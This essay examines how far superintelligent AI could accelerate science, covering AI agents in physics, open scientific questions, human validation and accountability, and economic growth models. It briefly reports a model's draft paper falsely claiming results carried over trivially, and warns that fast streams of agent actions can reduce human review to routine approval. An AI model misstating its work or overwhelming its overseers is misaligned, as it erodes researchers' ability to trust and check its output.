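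A supporter of the fast view can reply that a better theorist might not need the bigger accelerator, because theorists can reject a theory that contradicts itself without any data. In 1977 Benjamin Lee, Chris Quigg and Harry Thacker calculated that if there were no Higgs boson, or if it were heavier than about 1 TeV, the probabilities of some particle collisions would exceed 100%. Physicists could therefore be confident, decades before the LHC started, that a collider of that power would find either the Higgs boson or something else in its place.

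A similar argument might one day show that only one theory can combine gravity with the known particles. Science 2.0 correctly objects that a consistent theory can describe a universe that isn't ours, but the objection would be much weaker if every alternative turned out to be inconsistent. However, physicists may not get another guarantee as useful as the one from 1977, because with the Higgs boson's mass now known, the Standard Model's calculations stay consistent up to energies far beyond any planned collider.

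The decisive signal might also be in data that physicists already have. In 2009 Lisa Goodenough and Dan Hooper searched public data from the Fermi space telescope and found more gamma rays than expected coming from the centre of our galaxy. Dark matter particles destroying one another could produce the extra gamma rays, but so could thousands of faint, spinning neutron stars, and astronomers still disagree about which is the source.

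AI can already do much of this searching. An analysis of collider data usually takes years, often most of a doctoral student's time. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) describes a complete analysis in which Claude Code, a coding agent, selected the collisions, estimated the errors and wrote the report. Human oversight was mostly limited to a check before the agents saw the real result. In *Agentic AI -- Physicist Collaboration in Experimental Particle Physics* (2026), physicists had Claude and GPT analyse archived data from LEP, a collider that CERN shut down in 2000.

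Physicists have not kept most of the LHC's data, however. Bunches of protons cross inside its detectors up to 40 million times a second, and the detectors keep full records of only about one crossing in ten thousand. If a new particle appeared only in the unrecorded crossings, even the most intelligent AI could not find it now. The US Department of Energy hopes that an AI will "identify anomalies pointing to new physics" and propose theories to explain them. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit quotes this plan in *Some Notes on AI* and finds it unpromising, though he says his opinions about AI aren't based on any expertise.

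### Cheaper experiments

Amodei's example looks weaker for experiments that don't need an accelerator. In 1998 Giovanni Amelino-Camelia and colleagues pointed out that if space is grainy at the tiny scale of quantum gravity, very high-energy light might travel at a slightly different speed from other light. Over billions of light-years, the difference in arrival time could reach about a second. In 2009 the Fermi telescope recorded a burst of gamma rays from about seven billion light-years away, and its most energetic light arrived within a second of the start. This observation, made with an existing telescope, ruled out the simplest version of the effect at the Planck energy.

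Another proposal, from 2017, would test whether gravity is a quantum force. Physicists would put each of two microscopic diamonds into a quantum state of being in two places at once, then check whether gravity alone could link their states. A positive result would be strong evidence that gravity obeys quantum rules, though it would not show which theory of quantum gravity is right. The diamonds would weigh about 10⁻¹⁴ kg each. By early 2026, the heaviest objects physicists had put into such a state were clusters of sodium atoms, tens of millions of times lighter. A superintelligence might well find an easier version of the test.

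Computers have already invented some good experiments. Leong (2026), in *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined*, describes how Mario Krenn, now a professor at the University of Tübingen, left an algorithm searching overnight for a quantum experiment that his team had failed to design. By the next day it had found a working design that nobody would have expected. The search could be quick because the laws of optics are known, so a computer can simulate an arrangement of lasers, mirrors and detectors and score it, much as FunSearch scored its collections of cards.

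In 2025 Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published 50 designs for gravitational-wave detectors that their program had found. In simulations, they outperform the best human designs for next-generation detectors. But such a detector has arms several kilometres long and takes years to build, and a better design hardly shortens that time.

Small experiments can save time as well as money. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes a Yale project in which Claude controls the laser pulses that hit a rubidium atom and collects the data. Claude can do in one night what would take a person a week. Logan Wright, who teaches a Yale class on AI in physics, wants to design experiments in which machines control every input and output, so that an AI can run the whole experiment.

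So Amodei is probably too pessimistic about what better theorists could do without a new accelerator. But only some theories can be tested cheaply. If dark matter consists of particles that interact only through gravity, for example, physicists may have no way to detect an individual particle.

### What AI does in theoretical physics now

Today's AI systems contribute mainly calculations. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for the hardest problems they could supply and collected 50 whose answers nobody had published. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day. One problem is to find the four-dimensional equivalent of a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions, which took one of the original authors about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the internet, solved 49 of the 50 without hints, at an average cost of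 less than $3 per problem. It solved 46 without the internet, so it seems to have memorised much of the literature.

Astra at first seemed to do worse. But when the specialists rechecked several answers that disagreed with theirs, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin had written one of the wrong solutions. He now has Astra check one of his old papers a day, and it returns comments on nearly all of them.

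The test has some weaknesses. Chandra and colleagues ran each system only once, and some contributors had used AI to help solve their own problems, so the answers may have leaked. The team also describes the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result. Astra does much worse when nobody knows the answer. It averaged 14% on the 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics in *OpenProblemBench* (2026), the best score of the systems tested. Even so, a system that solves one in seven of the problems specialists have left open could add a lot to physics.

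Physicists have confirmed some of the new results. Andrew Strominger of Harvard University had stalled on a conjecture about gluons, the particles that carry the force inside atomic nuclei. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that one OpenAI model proposed the answer and another proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. Strominger said the physicists might have found a trick the next day, or might never have solved it.

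In September, Claude finished a notoriously long calculation of how six particles scatter. It cost one or two thousand dollars, and an expert confirmed the result. According to Woit's *Some HEP-TH News*, Claude seems to have used known methods. The calculation also uses a simplified theory that does not describe our universe, so the result has no direct bearing on what dark matter is or how gravity works.

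AI can also write a physics paper much faster than people can check one. Sky News Arabia describes a researcher who asked ChatGPT and Claude for ideas in high-energy physics, then let them choose a topic and draft a paper together. They finished within hours, but people took weeks to check it. In *AI usage in string theory, a case study*, Wrase (2026) describes asking both models to write a paper on the same topic, section by section. Within a few hours he had two drafts of almost 50 pages each. Claude often wrote that earlier results carried over trivially to the general case, which was wrong. ChatGPT's draft was much better, but he and his colleagues were still checking its equations when he wrote in March 2026. He suggests that physicists may start with the finished paper and do the calculations afterwards. The models he used are already out of date, so newer drafts probably contain fewer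 mistakes.

Chandra and colleagues think current agents lack physicists' "taste" in problems. When asked for new questions, the agents focus on details that a person might find uninteresting. A good researcher who gets stuck can switch to a simpler problem that is just as interesting, but in the team's experience the agents are not good at this. The team says it cannot quantify these impressions and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

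Taste matters for quantum gravity and dark energy because someone still has to find the right concept and turn it into something that can be calculated. Chandra and colleagues know of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an autonomous agent, but that could change as suddenly as it did in mathematics.

### How life began

Much of the evidence about how life began is gone. The Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago, and the oldest widely accepted fossils are about 3.5 billion years old. By comparing the genes of living species, biologists estimated in 2024 that the last common ancestor of all living things lived about 4.2 billion years ago. That ancestor was already a fairly complex cell, so life must have begun earlier, and hardly any rock survives from that time. If the world today would be the same whether life started in a pond or at a vent on the sea floor, no amount of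 reasoning could show which happened.

Asteroids have kept some evidence of the early chemistry. In 2025 scientists reported that dust a NASA spacecraft had brought back from the asteroid Bennu contained 14 of the 20 amino acids that living things use to make proteins, and all five of the bases that serve as letters in DNA and RNA. The ingredients of life were therefore probably common, but finding them doesn't explain how they came together.

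Chemists can find out how life could have begun without knowing how it actually began. They need a recipe that leads from simple molecules to something that copies itself and evolves, under conditions the early Earth might have had. They have managed some of the steps. In 2009 one team made two of the four building blocks of RNA from simple chemicals. Another made a pair of RNA molecules that copied each other and doubled in number about every hour, but only because the researchers supplied the two halves of each molecule ready-made.

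A superintelligence could help a great deal in finding the missing steps in the origin of life, by working out which of countless possible reactions are worth testing. Many of these reactions take only hours or days, so the work could go quickly. But if it found five sets of reactions that could each produce life, we still might not know which one did so on Earth. Signs of a separate origin of life elsewhere would at least suggest how easily life begins. Scientists could look for them in samples from Mars, which China plans to bring back in about 2031 with a mission launching in 2028.

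### Why there is conscious experience

Neuroscientists can often tell from brain activity whether someone is conscious, and they know a good deal about what the brain does when a person sees a face. They can't explain why any of this activity comes with an experience, such as the way red looks to the person seeing it. In 1995 David Chalmers named this the hard problem of consciousness. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 62% accepted or leaned towards the view that the problem exists, and 30% thought it doesn't. Philosophers who deny it generally expect that nothing will be left to explain once science has explained everything the brain does, including why people say they have experiences.

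Experiments can count against particular theories of consciousness. In 2025 a large team published a test of two leading theories, which supporters of both had helped to design. One holds that a perception becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the brain playing a large part. The other, integrated information theory, identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts affect one another as a whole, and predicts that it will be found mainly towards the back of the brain. The results, from 256 people, contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither side abandoned its theory. More than a hundred researchers had already signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

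People therefore disagree about which theories are scientific as well as which is true. We can observe what others do and say, but not their experiences, so a superintelligence might find the correct theory and have no way to prove it to us. It might also find an argument that shows one side is confused, without needing any new measurement. Philosophers have looked for such an argument for centuries without success, which is evidence, but not proof, that there isn't one.

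The last column of this table gives rough judgements:

| Question | What it lacks | What reasoning alone could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| How do gravity and quantum theory fit together? | Calculations, probably a concept, and a measurement to choose between theories | Perhaps a complete theory, but confirmation only if every rival proves inconsistent |
| What is dark matter? | A measurement | Better advice on where to look, but probably not the answer |
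| What is dark energy? | A measurement of whether it changes, and a concept that explains its amount | Possibly the concept, but not the measurement |
| How did life begin? | A recipe that works, and a record that is mostly lost | Much of the search for a recipe, but very little about which route nature took |
| Why is there conscious experience? | Agreement on what would count as an answer, and perhaps a concept | Possibly the whole answer, possibly almost nothing |

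## Choosing, checking and understanding machine results

If a superintelligence found an argument that settled why conscious experience exists, people would still have to decide whether to believe it. On the gradual view, much of science would work this way. Machines would propose explanations and calculate their consequences, while people and institutions chose the questions, decided which proposals deserved laboratory time, judged the evidence and built on what they understood. Some of these jobs may always need people, while others may need them only because today's AI does them badly.

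DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations reduce them to forty. The programme picks six to make, but there is only enough instrument time to measure two. Before anyone can say that a material works, someone has to connect the measurements to records of how the samples were made and how the instrument was calibrated. The project leader may also have to choose between the sample that researchers would learn the most from and the one that an urgent project needs.

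### What stays scarce when reasoning is cheap

DeBardeleben assumes that AI has become better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that can be done on a computer. He argues that four things would then limit science. The first is selection, or deciding which questions and proposals deserve attention. The second is physical access to instruments, samples and observations. The third is validation, or working out which claims the evidence supports. The fourth is institutional choice, or deciding whether to act on those claims and taking responsibility for the decision.

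He himself raises the serious objection that capable agents should make selection and validation easier too, since both consist largely of reasoning. He answers that a limit remains wherever a task needs something that inference can't supply. A model can't use a measurement that nobody has made, and authority and public legitimacy have to come from an institution.

This is convincing about measurements. But if selection and validation stay scarce only where they depend on new measurements or on authority, the four scarcities reduce to two, one physical and one social. The physical one would limit any mind, however intelligent, while the social one depends on laws and customs, which people can change. DeBardeleben also works for an institution whose instruments, controlled materials and secret data would become more valuable if he is right, though he admits that such laboratories have no special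 advantage in mathematics.

Abundant reasoning can also help researchers get more from limited physical access. Suppose that ten of the 10,000 compositions would survive the extreme environment. If the programme measured two at random, it would have about a 0.2% chance of finding one of the ten. If simulations first narrowed the choice to forty compositions, including five of the ten, measuring two of the forty at random would raise that chance to about 24%. The programme would be more than a hundred times as likely to succeed without a faster instrument. This works only if the simulations are reliable, which researchers can establish only by comparing them with measurements.

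### Choosing what to study

Krenn, whose algorithm designed a quantum experiment overnight, tested how well AI can suggest research. He trained a system on millions of papers, had it propose personalised projects, and asked more than 100 scientists to rate them from 1 to 5. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*, most of the ideas got a 1, but about a quarter got a 4 or 5, meaning "interesting" or "very interesting". Krenn wasn't sure he could produce so many interesting ideas himself. The test was in 2024, and newer systems would probably do better.

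Picking out the good ideas automatically is harder. In a test DeBardeleben cites, AI systems ranked hypotheses, and scoring them by a model's own confidence worked better than asking a language model to judge them, but was still far from reliable. There is no obvious reason why a superintelligence would share this weakness. It should be better than any committee at identifying the most informative experiment.

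Even a good ranking can fail if it considers proposals one at a time, because each project may look sensible while all of them rest on the same mistake. If every laboratory working on the pancreatic tumour tried to block the suspected protein, perhaps none would discover that it was the wrong target. DeBardeleben therefore wants facilities to reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn the prevailing assumptions, a rule a machine could follow as well as a person.

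People have a better claim to choose when the choice is about values. The physicist Alvin Weinberg argued in the 1960s that scientific merit alone cannot settle which competent research deserves support. No measurement can show whether a country should spend its next billion dollars studying pancreatic cancer or dark matter. A machine could predict the results of each choice, and perhaps what voters would prefer after long reflection, but it would still be trying to find out what people want. People wouldn't have to choose often, though, since a government could set its priorities once a year and let machines choose millions of experiments in between.

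### Testing what machines propose

Google DeepMind describes a similar shortage in its report on AI agents, which draws on interviews with ten of its own researchers and engineers. The report starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances through conjectures and refutations. It argues that AI has made conjectures easy to produce, but that refutations are still "physical and institutional", and therefore slow and expensive. The company wants governments to open public laboratories to more researchers, fund automated ones and let peer reviewers use AI. DeBardeleben would presumably welcome these changes, but more laboratories would not remove his fourth limit, because someone would still have to decide which risks to accept.

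Checking can be slow even without a laboratory. In February 2026 mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof. Google DeepMind's Aletheia had the best result, solving six within the week allowed. Thang Luong, who led the project, warns of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. Formal proof checking removes much of the reviewing burden in mathematics. In other fields, one invented claim on page 10 of a report can invalidate the rest, and it may take an expert to notice it. AlphaFold's confidence estimates for each part of a prediction help its users, but nobody yet knows how to get equally trustworthy estimates for open-ended reasoning.

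It may also take an expert to tell whether an idea is new. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a criticism of Co-Scientist by Derek Lowe, who writes about drug discovery. The system's developers had said that one of its suggestions for treating leukaemia was novel, but Lowe pointed out that other researchers had already investigated the same pathway. He also thought that people had done more to frame the problem and choose the candidates than the developers acknowledged.

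A second AI can check the first. If each misses 10% of errors and they make their mistakes independently, only 1% get past both. If they learned from the same data and have the same blind spots, nearly all of the 10% may get through. DeBardeleben therefore trusts independent data and physical tests more than agreement among similar models. People share blind spots too, so the check needs to be independent whether or not a person does it. For example, if a test shows that a drug leaves tumour cells alive, the prediction that it would kill them is wrong, regardless of whether a person or a machine reads the result.

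In the long run, then, validation may not need people, but today it often does. Issues in Science and Technology's *Charting a Course for AI in Science* notes that many research tasks have no answer key for scoring an AI. Scientists have to judge the output themselves, and they learn to do this partly through routine work, such as running failed experiments and noticing odd readings. DeBardeleben and Jedlička worry that AI will take over this work before young scientists can learn from it. If that happens, we could lose the ability to check machines' results while those results still need human checking.

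### Answering for the outcome

Accountability is DeBardeleben's best reason for keeping people involved. An official who approves a reckless experiment can lose their career. Training can influence how an AI agent behaves, but an institution can't hold present agents to account in the same way, because the agents' future doesn't depend on what they do now. So although an agent can estimate the danger of a new drug, DeBardeleben thinks an authorised person or body has to accept the risk of giving it to a patient.

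This doesn't require a person at every step. DeBardeleben would let agents carry out low-risk work alone, as long as a named owner took responsibility for anything consequential. A committee could approve a plan for a thousand experiments on tumour cells in one meeting and hold another before the first patient received the drug, so human approval would pause the project only a few times.

But the committee also has to understand what it is approving. If it approves everything, it causes little delay but gives little protection. DeBardeleben cites a warning by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues that a fast, dense stream of agent actions can overload its supervisors and turn their review into routine approval.

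### More papers without more progress

Even if people remain in charge, faster work may not mean faster progress. In *Could AI slow science?*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to extra lanes on a road where a toll booth causes the traffic jam. They say that the number of papers published annually grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while the rate of progress stayed constant or fell. For instance, scientists in several fields compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s and rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones.

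Narayanan and Kapoor admit that every such measure has flaws. One of the best-known studies found that "disruptive" papers, which lead later researchers to stop citing older work, make up a shrinking share of the literature. *Nature* was still publishing arguments about that result in August 2026, including *Reply to: Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption* (2026). Also, if the number of papers grows while science advances at a constant rate, progress per paper falls even though science has not slowed down. More papers could still help a little.

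AI can make things worse only if the flood of papers itself does harm. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that it does, because scientists can read only so much. When a field publishes too many papers, its members fall back on the ones everybody already cites, and unusual ideas get lost. They also found that machine learning had led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. But an AI that could read every paper carefully might find the lost ideas and many of the errors. One reader of their essay objects that they were writing about the language models of July 2025, whereas the company leaders they were answering had predicted the effects of very different systems.

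The essay is related to a broader argument about whether AI is a "normal" general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in April 2025 that it is, as Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates invention from the later stages in which companies develop products and people adopt them, so a sudden invention may still have gradual effects. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that slow effects would not make AI similar to earlier technologies. That seems right, since a machine that replaced scientists would be a new kind of thing even if it took decades to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor treat science as a special case, because scientists are adopting AI much faster than they are improving their quality control.

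### Successful careers and narrower topics

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, is the largest study so far of AI's effect on science. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model classified the papers by their titles and abstracts, and identified about 311,000 (0.75%) that used AI. Its labels agreed well with those of human experts, with a score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect.

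To measure the range of topics, the researchers used another model to place each paper in a 768-dimensional space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took equal-sized batches of AI papers and other papers, and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper.

| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published per scientist each year | 3.02 times as many | 1 |
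| Citations per scientist each year | 4.84 times as many | 1 |
| Expected time before leading a project | 7.33 years | 8.70 years |
| Junior scientists per team | 1.99 | 2.89 |
| Range of topics in a batch of papers | 4.63% narrower | – |
| How often papers that cite the same work also cite each other | 22% less | – |

Scientists who use AI tend to have more successful careers, but AI papers as a group cover a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues think the range is narrower mainly because AI works best where data are plentiful. They worry that scientists will neglect questions with little data, such as how natural phenomena originated. The history of early life is one example.

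Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish that AI caused these differences. The career benefits remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but ambitious people may still be more likely to take up a new tool. The narrowing is also small and describes only the AI papers. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, so it could hardly have made science as a whole much narrower. Most of the papers predate language models, and the data end in March 2025, before the recent research agents. Hao and colleagues add that a narrower focus can be useful, because it helps scientists repeat one another's results and find solid solutions to important problems.

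*Will AI spark a scientific renaissance — or a diffuse monoculture?*, which discusses the study, suggests that small groups with good judgement and effective AI can now do work that once took large teams. They might try a wider range of questions, or they might all follow the same suggestions. We cannot tell from the study which will happen with today's agents, let alone with a superintelligence.

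### Predictions that work without an explanation

AI could also give scientists excellent predictions but leave them with a wrong theory, or none. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the old astronomical model in which the planets circled the Earth. Astronomers could match the planets' movements by adding epicycles, small circles that moved along larger ones. The predictions were good enough that many planetariums still use the model, but it gave a false picture of the solar system.

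They argue that greater accuracy alone could never have led anyone to put the Sun at the centre. This is right about Nicolaus Copernicus, whose system of 1543 was no more accurate overall than the Earth-centred one and also used epicycles. But in the early 1600s Johannes Kepler gave up circular orbits partly because his best circular model put Mars in the wrong place by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. A small but persistent error in a prediction can show that a theory is wrong, though someone still has to look for a better one.

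An AI can now make the same kind of prediction without a theory. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a model that Vafa and colleagues trained on ten million planetary orbits. It predicted orbits extremely well but hadn't discovered the law of gravity. Such a model is useful for familiar solar systems. But Le Verrier could find Neptune only because he knew how one planet pulls on another and could work out what an unseen planet would do.

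Medicine has the same problem. Irregular heartbeats predicted sudden death, but drugs that suppressed them killed patients. The prediction was based on people who hadn't taken the drugs, so it didn't show what the drugs would do. A machine with a correct explanation should be able to predict the effects of an intervention, and people can test those predictions by experiment even if they can't follow the explanation.

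### Whether people can understand any explanation

Malone (2026), in *AI's black box problem*, asks what happens if AI produces answers that we don't or can't understand. A better teacher may be all we need to grasp an answer we don't understand yet, but no amount of study would help with one we can't understand.

The physicist David Deutsch denies that there are any answers of the second kind. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers". Part of his argument comes from the theory of computation. Given enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, and so can a person with a pencil and enough paper. So a superintelligence may think much faster and remember much more than we do, but Deutsch thinks technology can make up these differences. If something remained incomprehensible even then, he says,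 we would have to treat it as having no explanation, which is much like believing in magic.

The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view. In 1989 he argued that minds can be closed to certain ideas, as a monkey's is to the idea of an electron. He thinks ours may be closed to the explanation of consciousness. Noam Chomsky makes a similar point about rats, which can learn many mazes but not one in which the correct turns depend on prime numbers. Deutsch can reply that people, unlike monkeys and rats, can create explanations, and that there is no sign of a further threshold above ours. But a mind below such a threshold might not see any sign of it.

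Deutsch's argument from computation also has a gap. In a 1980 thought experiment, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding any Chinese. Similarly, a person could in principle work through a superintelligence's reasoning with a pencil and still not understand it. Deutsch's claim holds only if people can also turn the steps into ideas they can use.

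At ten seconds a line, a person would need almost 24 working years to read the original 17 million lines of the Riemann Hypothesis proof, but only about five weeks to read the rewritten version. Understanding either version would take longer. Still, an answer can look hopelessly long only because nobody has simplified it. Other answers may have no short version. If a tumour's behaviour depended on ten thousand interactions with no pattern among them, a complete explanation would have to list them all. Deutsch might still be right that people could eventually understand such an explanation, but it would be of little help to a doctor who had to choose a treatment this year.

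### When only a machine understands the answer

Scientific progress might not need human understanding at every step, because machines can build on one another's results. But small chances of error add up along a chain of results. Proof checkers and experiments can catch many mistakes without anyone understanding the whole chain. People already rely on knowledge they don't have themselves. For example, no single physicist understands every part of a large particle detector. In that case, though, physicists can question colleagues who understand the other parts.

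If we stop trying to understand, we may also lose interest in whole subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor recall the mathematician William Thurston, who proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians left the field even though interesting problems remained. His papers were also hard to understand. Thurston concluded that mathematicians want understanding more than a collection of answers. A superintelligence could have the same effect on many fields at once, unless it explained its results well.

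People given a good explanation by a machine might believe that they understand more than they do. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* suggests this risk in its title, and describes the hope that AI will serve as an "Oracle", digesting a literature too large for any person. Scientists could test their understanding by predicting the result of a new experiment before asking the machine, as a teacher tests a student with an unfamiliar problem.

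When only a machine understands the answer to a scientific question, whether the question is solved depends on what people wanted from the answer. A patient with pancreatic cancer wants a drug that works, and the explanation can come later, as it did with aspirin. If trials showed that a machine's drug cured the disease, the problem would be solved for those patients, even if nobody could say why the drug worked.

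If a machine's theory of dark matter predicted every new measurement correctly, physicists would have good reason to believe it, and engineers might be able to use it. But if no person could understand the theory, physicists would know that the question had been answered and still be curious about the answer, much like someone who has read that a proof exists.

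## From research effort to years of progress

Economists usually measure technology by total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. They would count a machine's drug that cured patients as progress even if nobody could explain why it worked. The measure leaves out a good deal of science, since a confirmed theory of dark matter might not raise production at all. But economists can compare productivity with the number of researchers to estimate how much progress extra research has led to in the past and how much millions of automated researchers might achieve.

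### Why steady progress has needed more researchers

The standard equation, called the idea production function, is

growth rate of A = c S^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is above zero, growth slows as technology advances unless research effort keeps rising.

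The best-known evidence that β is above zero comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. It includes the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research that Thorstad cites. Research productivity has also fallen across the economy as a whole. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which draws on Bloom's work, reports that research effort has risen about twentyfold since 1930, while technological progress has stayed roughly constant.

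Chips are a favourable case. Bloom and colleagues estimate that each doubling of chip capacity raised the research effort needed to keep up the pace by about 15%, while each doubling of the economy's overall technology raised it nearly ninefold. This makes r about 0.3 for the whole economy, far below the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for AI software. With returns that low, science could not set off an explosion by supplying its own researchers. But AI companies would supply them, so science could still speed up as long as the number of automated researchers grew fast enough.

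Ideas may not be getting harder to find as quickly as these figures suggest. In an October 2026 post on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith cites an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that the average ability of American researchers has fallen by between 37% and 53% as research has expanded. The most able people tend to become researchers first, so later recruits are less productive. Adding more copies of an AI system would not lower their average ability.

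### What a thousandfold increase would buy

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, sets λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, as it roughly has since 1930, technology then improves by 1.25% a year. We can call a 1.25% improvement a year of progress. A hundred such years make technology about three and a half times as good.

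They also consider a more pessimistic curve. As the number of AI researchers grows, the work that is easiest to divide would get done first, and eventually almost everything left would have to wait for serial experiments. Speed might then rise only with the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold increase in effort would add the same amount of speed.

Suppose that research effort jumps overnight and stays at its new level for ten years. If ideas get harder to find at the same rate on both curves, and small increases in effort have the same effect, the equation gives these results:

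| Research effort | Years of progress in a decade, power curve | Years of progress in a decade, logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9 | 9 |
| Doubled | 14 | 13 |
| 1,000 times as much | 133 | 35 |
| 10 million times as much | 363 | 53 |

The curves hardly differ when effort doubles, but for a thousandfold increase one gives almost four times as much progress as the other. Past data give little evidence about which curve is right, because research effort has never risen a thousandfold, and economists have to estimate β from the same few decades of history.

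On the power curve, a thousandfold increase would bring about 62 of the 133 years of progress in the first twelve months, before the easier ideas ran out. That pace might be possible in mathematics, but it is hard to believe in medicine, where a single trial can last more than a year.

### When one step stays slow

A weak link is a necessary step that does not speed up, so it limits the speed of the whole project, as in Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the work on a cancer drug can't go any faster, the whole project can go at most ten times as fast. Economists took the idea partly from the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, even though almost every other part worked.

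The Stanford economist Charles Jones says that the computers on our desks have roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones explains that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide "what matrix to invert, what hypothesis to test".

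The limit is less strict if doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, every task is needed in a fixed proportion, and higher values allow more substitution. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most research that L people could do if machines had taken over a share α of the tasks and had unlimited computing power:

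R = L (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

If machines do nine-tenths of the tasks and σ is zero, people can do at most ten times as much research as before, because they can all work on the remaining tenth. If σ is 0.3, the limit is about 27 times. If machines do 99% of the tasks, the limits rise to 100 and about 720 times. As machines get faster, further gains in speed therefore matter less, and how quickly the human share of tasks shrinks matters more. If that share shrinks too slowly, growth slows however fast the machines become.

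This formula applies to work that researchers can move to. Moving researchers to a mouse experiment doesn't make the mice age faster, so the plain tenfold limit is a better guide for waiting time.

### Jones and Tonetti's model

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the idea of weak links to the whole American economy. In the model, people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Machines improve faster than people, so the economy gains when machines take over a task, but the tasks left to people hold back total output.

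The effect is strong. If AI did all the work of today's software, about 2% of the economy, with infinite productivity, total output would rise by less than 1% at Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3. If AI did half of all paid labour in the same way, about a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth. But these results depend heavily on σ. In the second case, output would rise by half at a σ of 0.5 and more than triple at 0.75.

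To set the model's other numbers, Jones and Tonetti estimated how fast machines have taken over tasks since 1950. There are no official statistics on this, so they asked ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic". Its answers imply that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. They also assume, based on introspection, that people get better at their tasks by 0.5% a year.

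Jones and Tonetti then let the economy in their model spend part of its output on research, which improves the machines and leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In an extreme case, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and income becomes infinite around 2060. The date shows when growth would accelerate without limit, although nobody expects income to be literally infinite. This would happen only if machines had taken over every human task. If people always had to do 3% of the tasks, growth would eventually fall back to the rate at which people improve.

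The paper describes its numbers as preliminary, and they have already changed. In a February version, summarised by Balsinde (2026) in *Past Automation and Future AI*, income took about two centuries to become infinite even with full automation.

Neither date is a forecast of scientific progress. In Jones and Tonetti's model, producing ideas takes the same mix of goods and services as producing anything else, so the need for people to care for dementia patients or teach kindergarten slows research too. But testing a drug in a laboratory doesn't require teaching kindergarten. If AI could do most research tasks before it could do most other jobs, science might accelerate long before the economy did.

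### Whether the slow part has to stay slow

A weak link limits progress only while it remains necessary and slow. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve all tasks generically, whereas real companies would have an intense incentive to improve the tasks holding them back. He also notes that the model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no stock of digital workers that companies could expand quickly. He concedes that suggesting these changes is vastly easier than building a model that includes them.

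Other economists have built models in which the slow tasks matter less. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one in which fast enough automation can produce runaway growth despite bottlenecks. In another, by Pascual Restrepo, AI eventually does every task that growth depends on. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) explains that people and computers then add to each other's output, so output can grow in line with computing power even if the number of people stays the same. The same paper argues, however, that human checking would become the new bottleneck.

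Growth forecasts depend heavily on how soon AI takes over the slow tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers, mainly because it predicts earlier automation.

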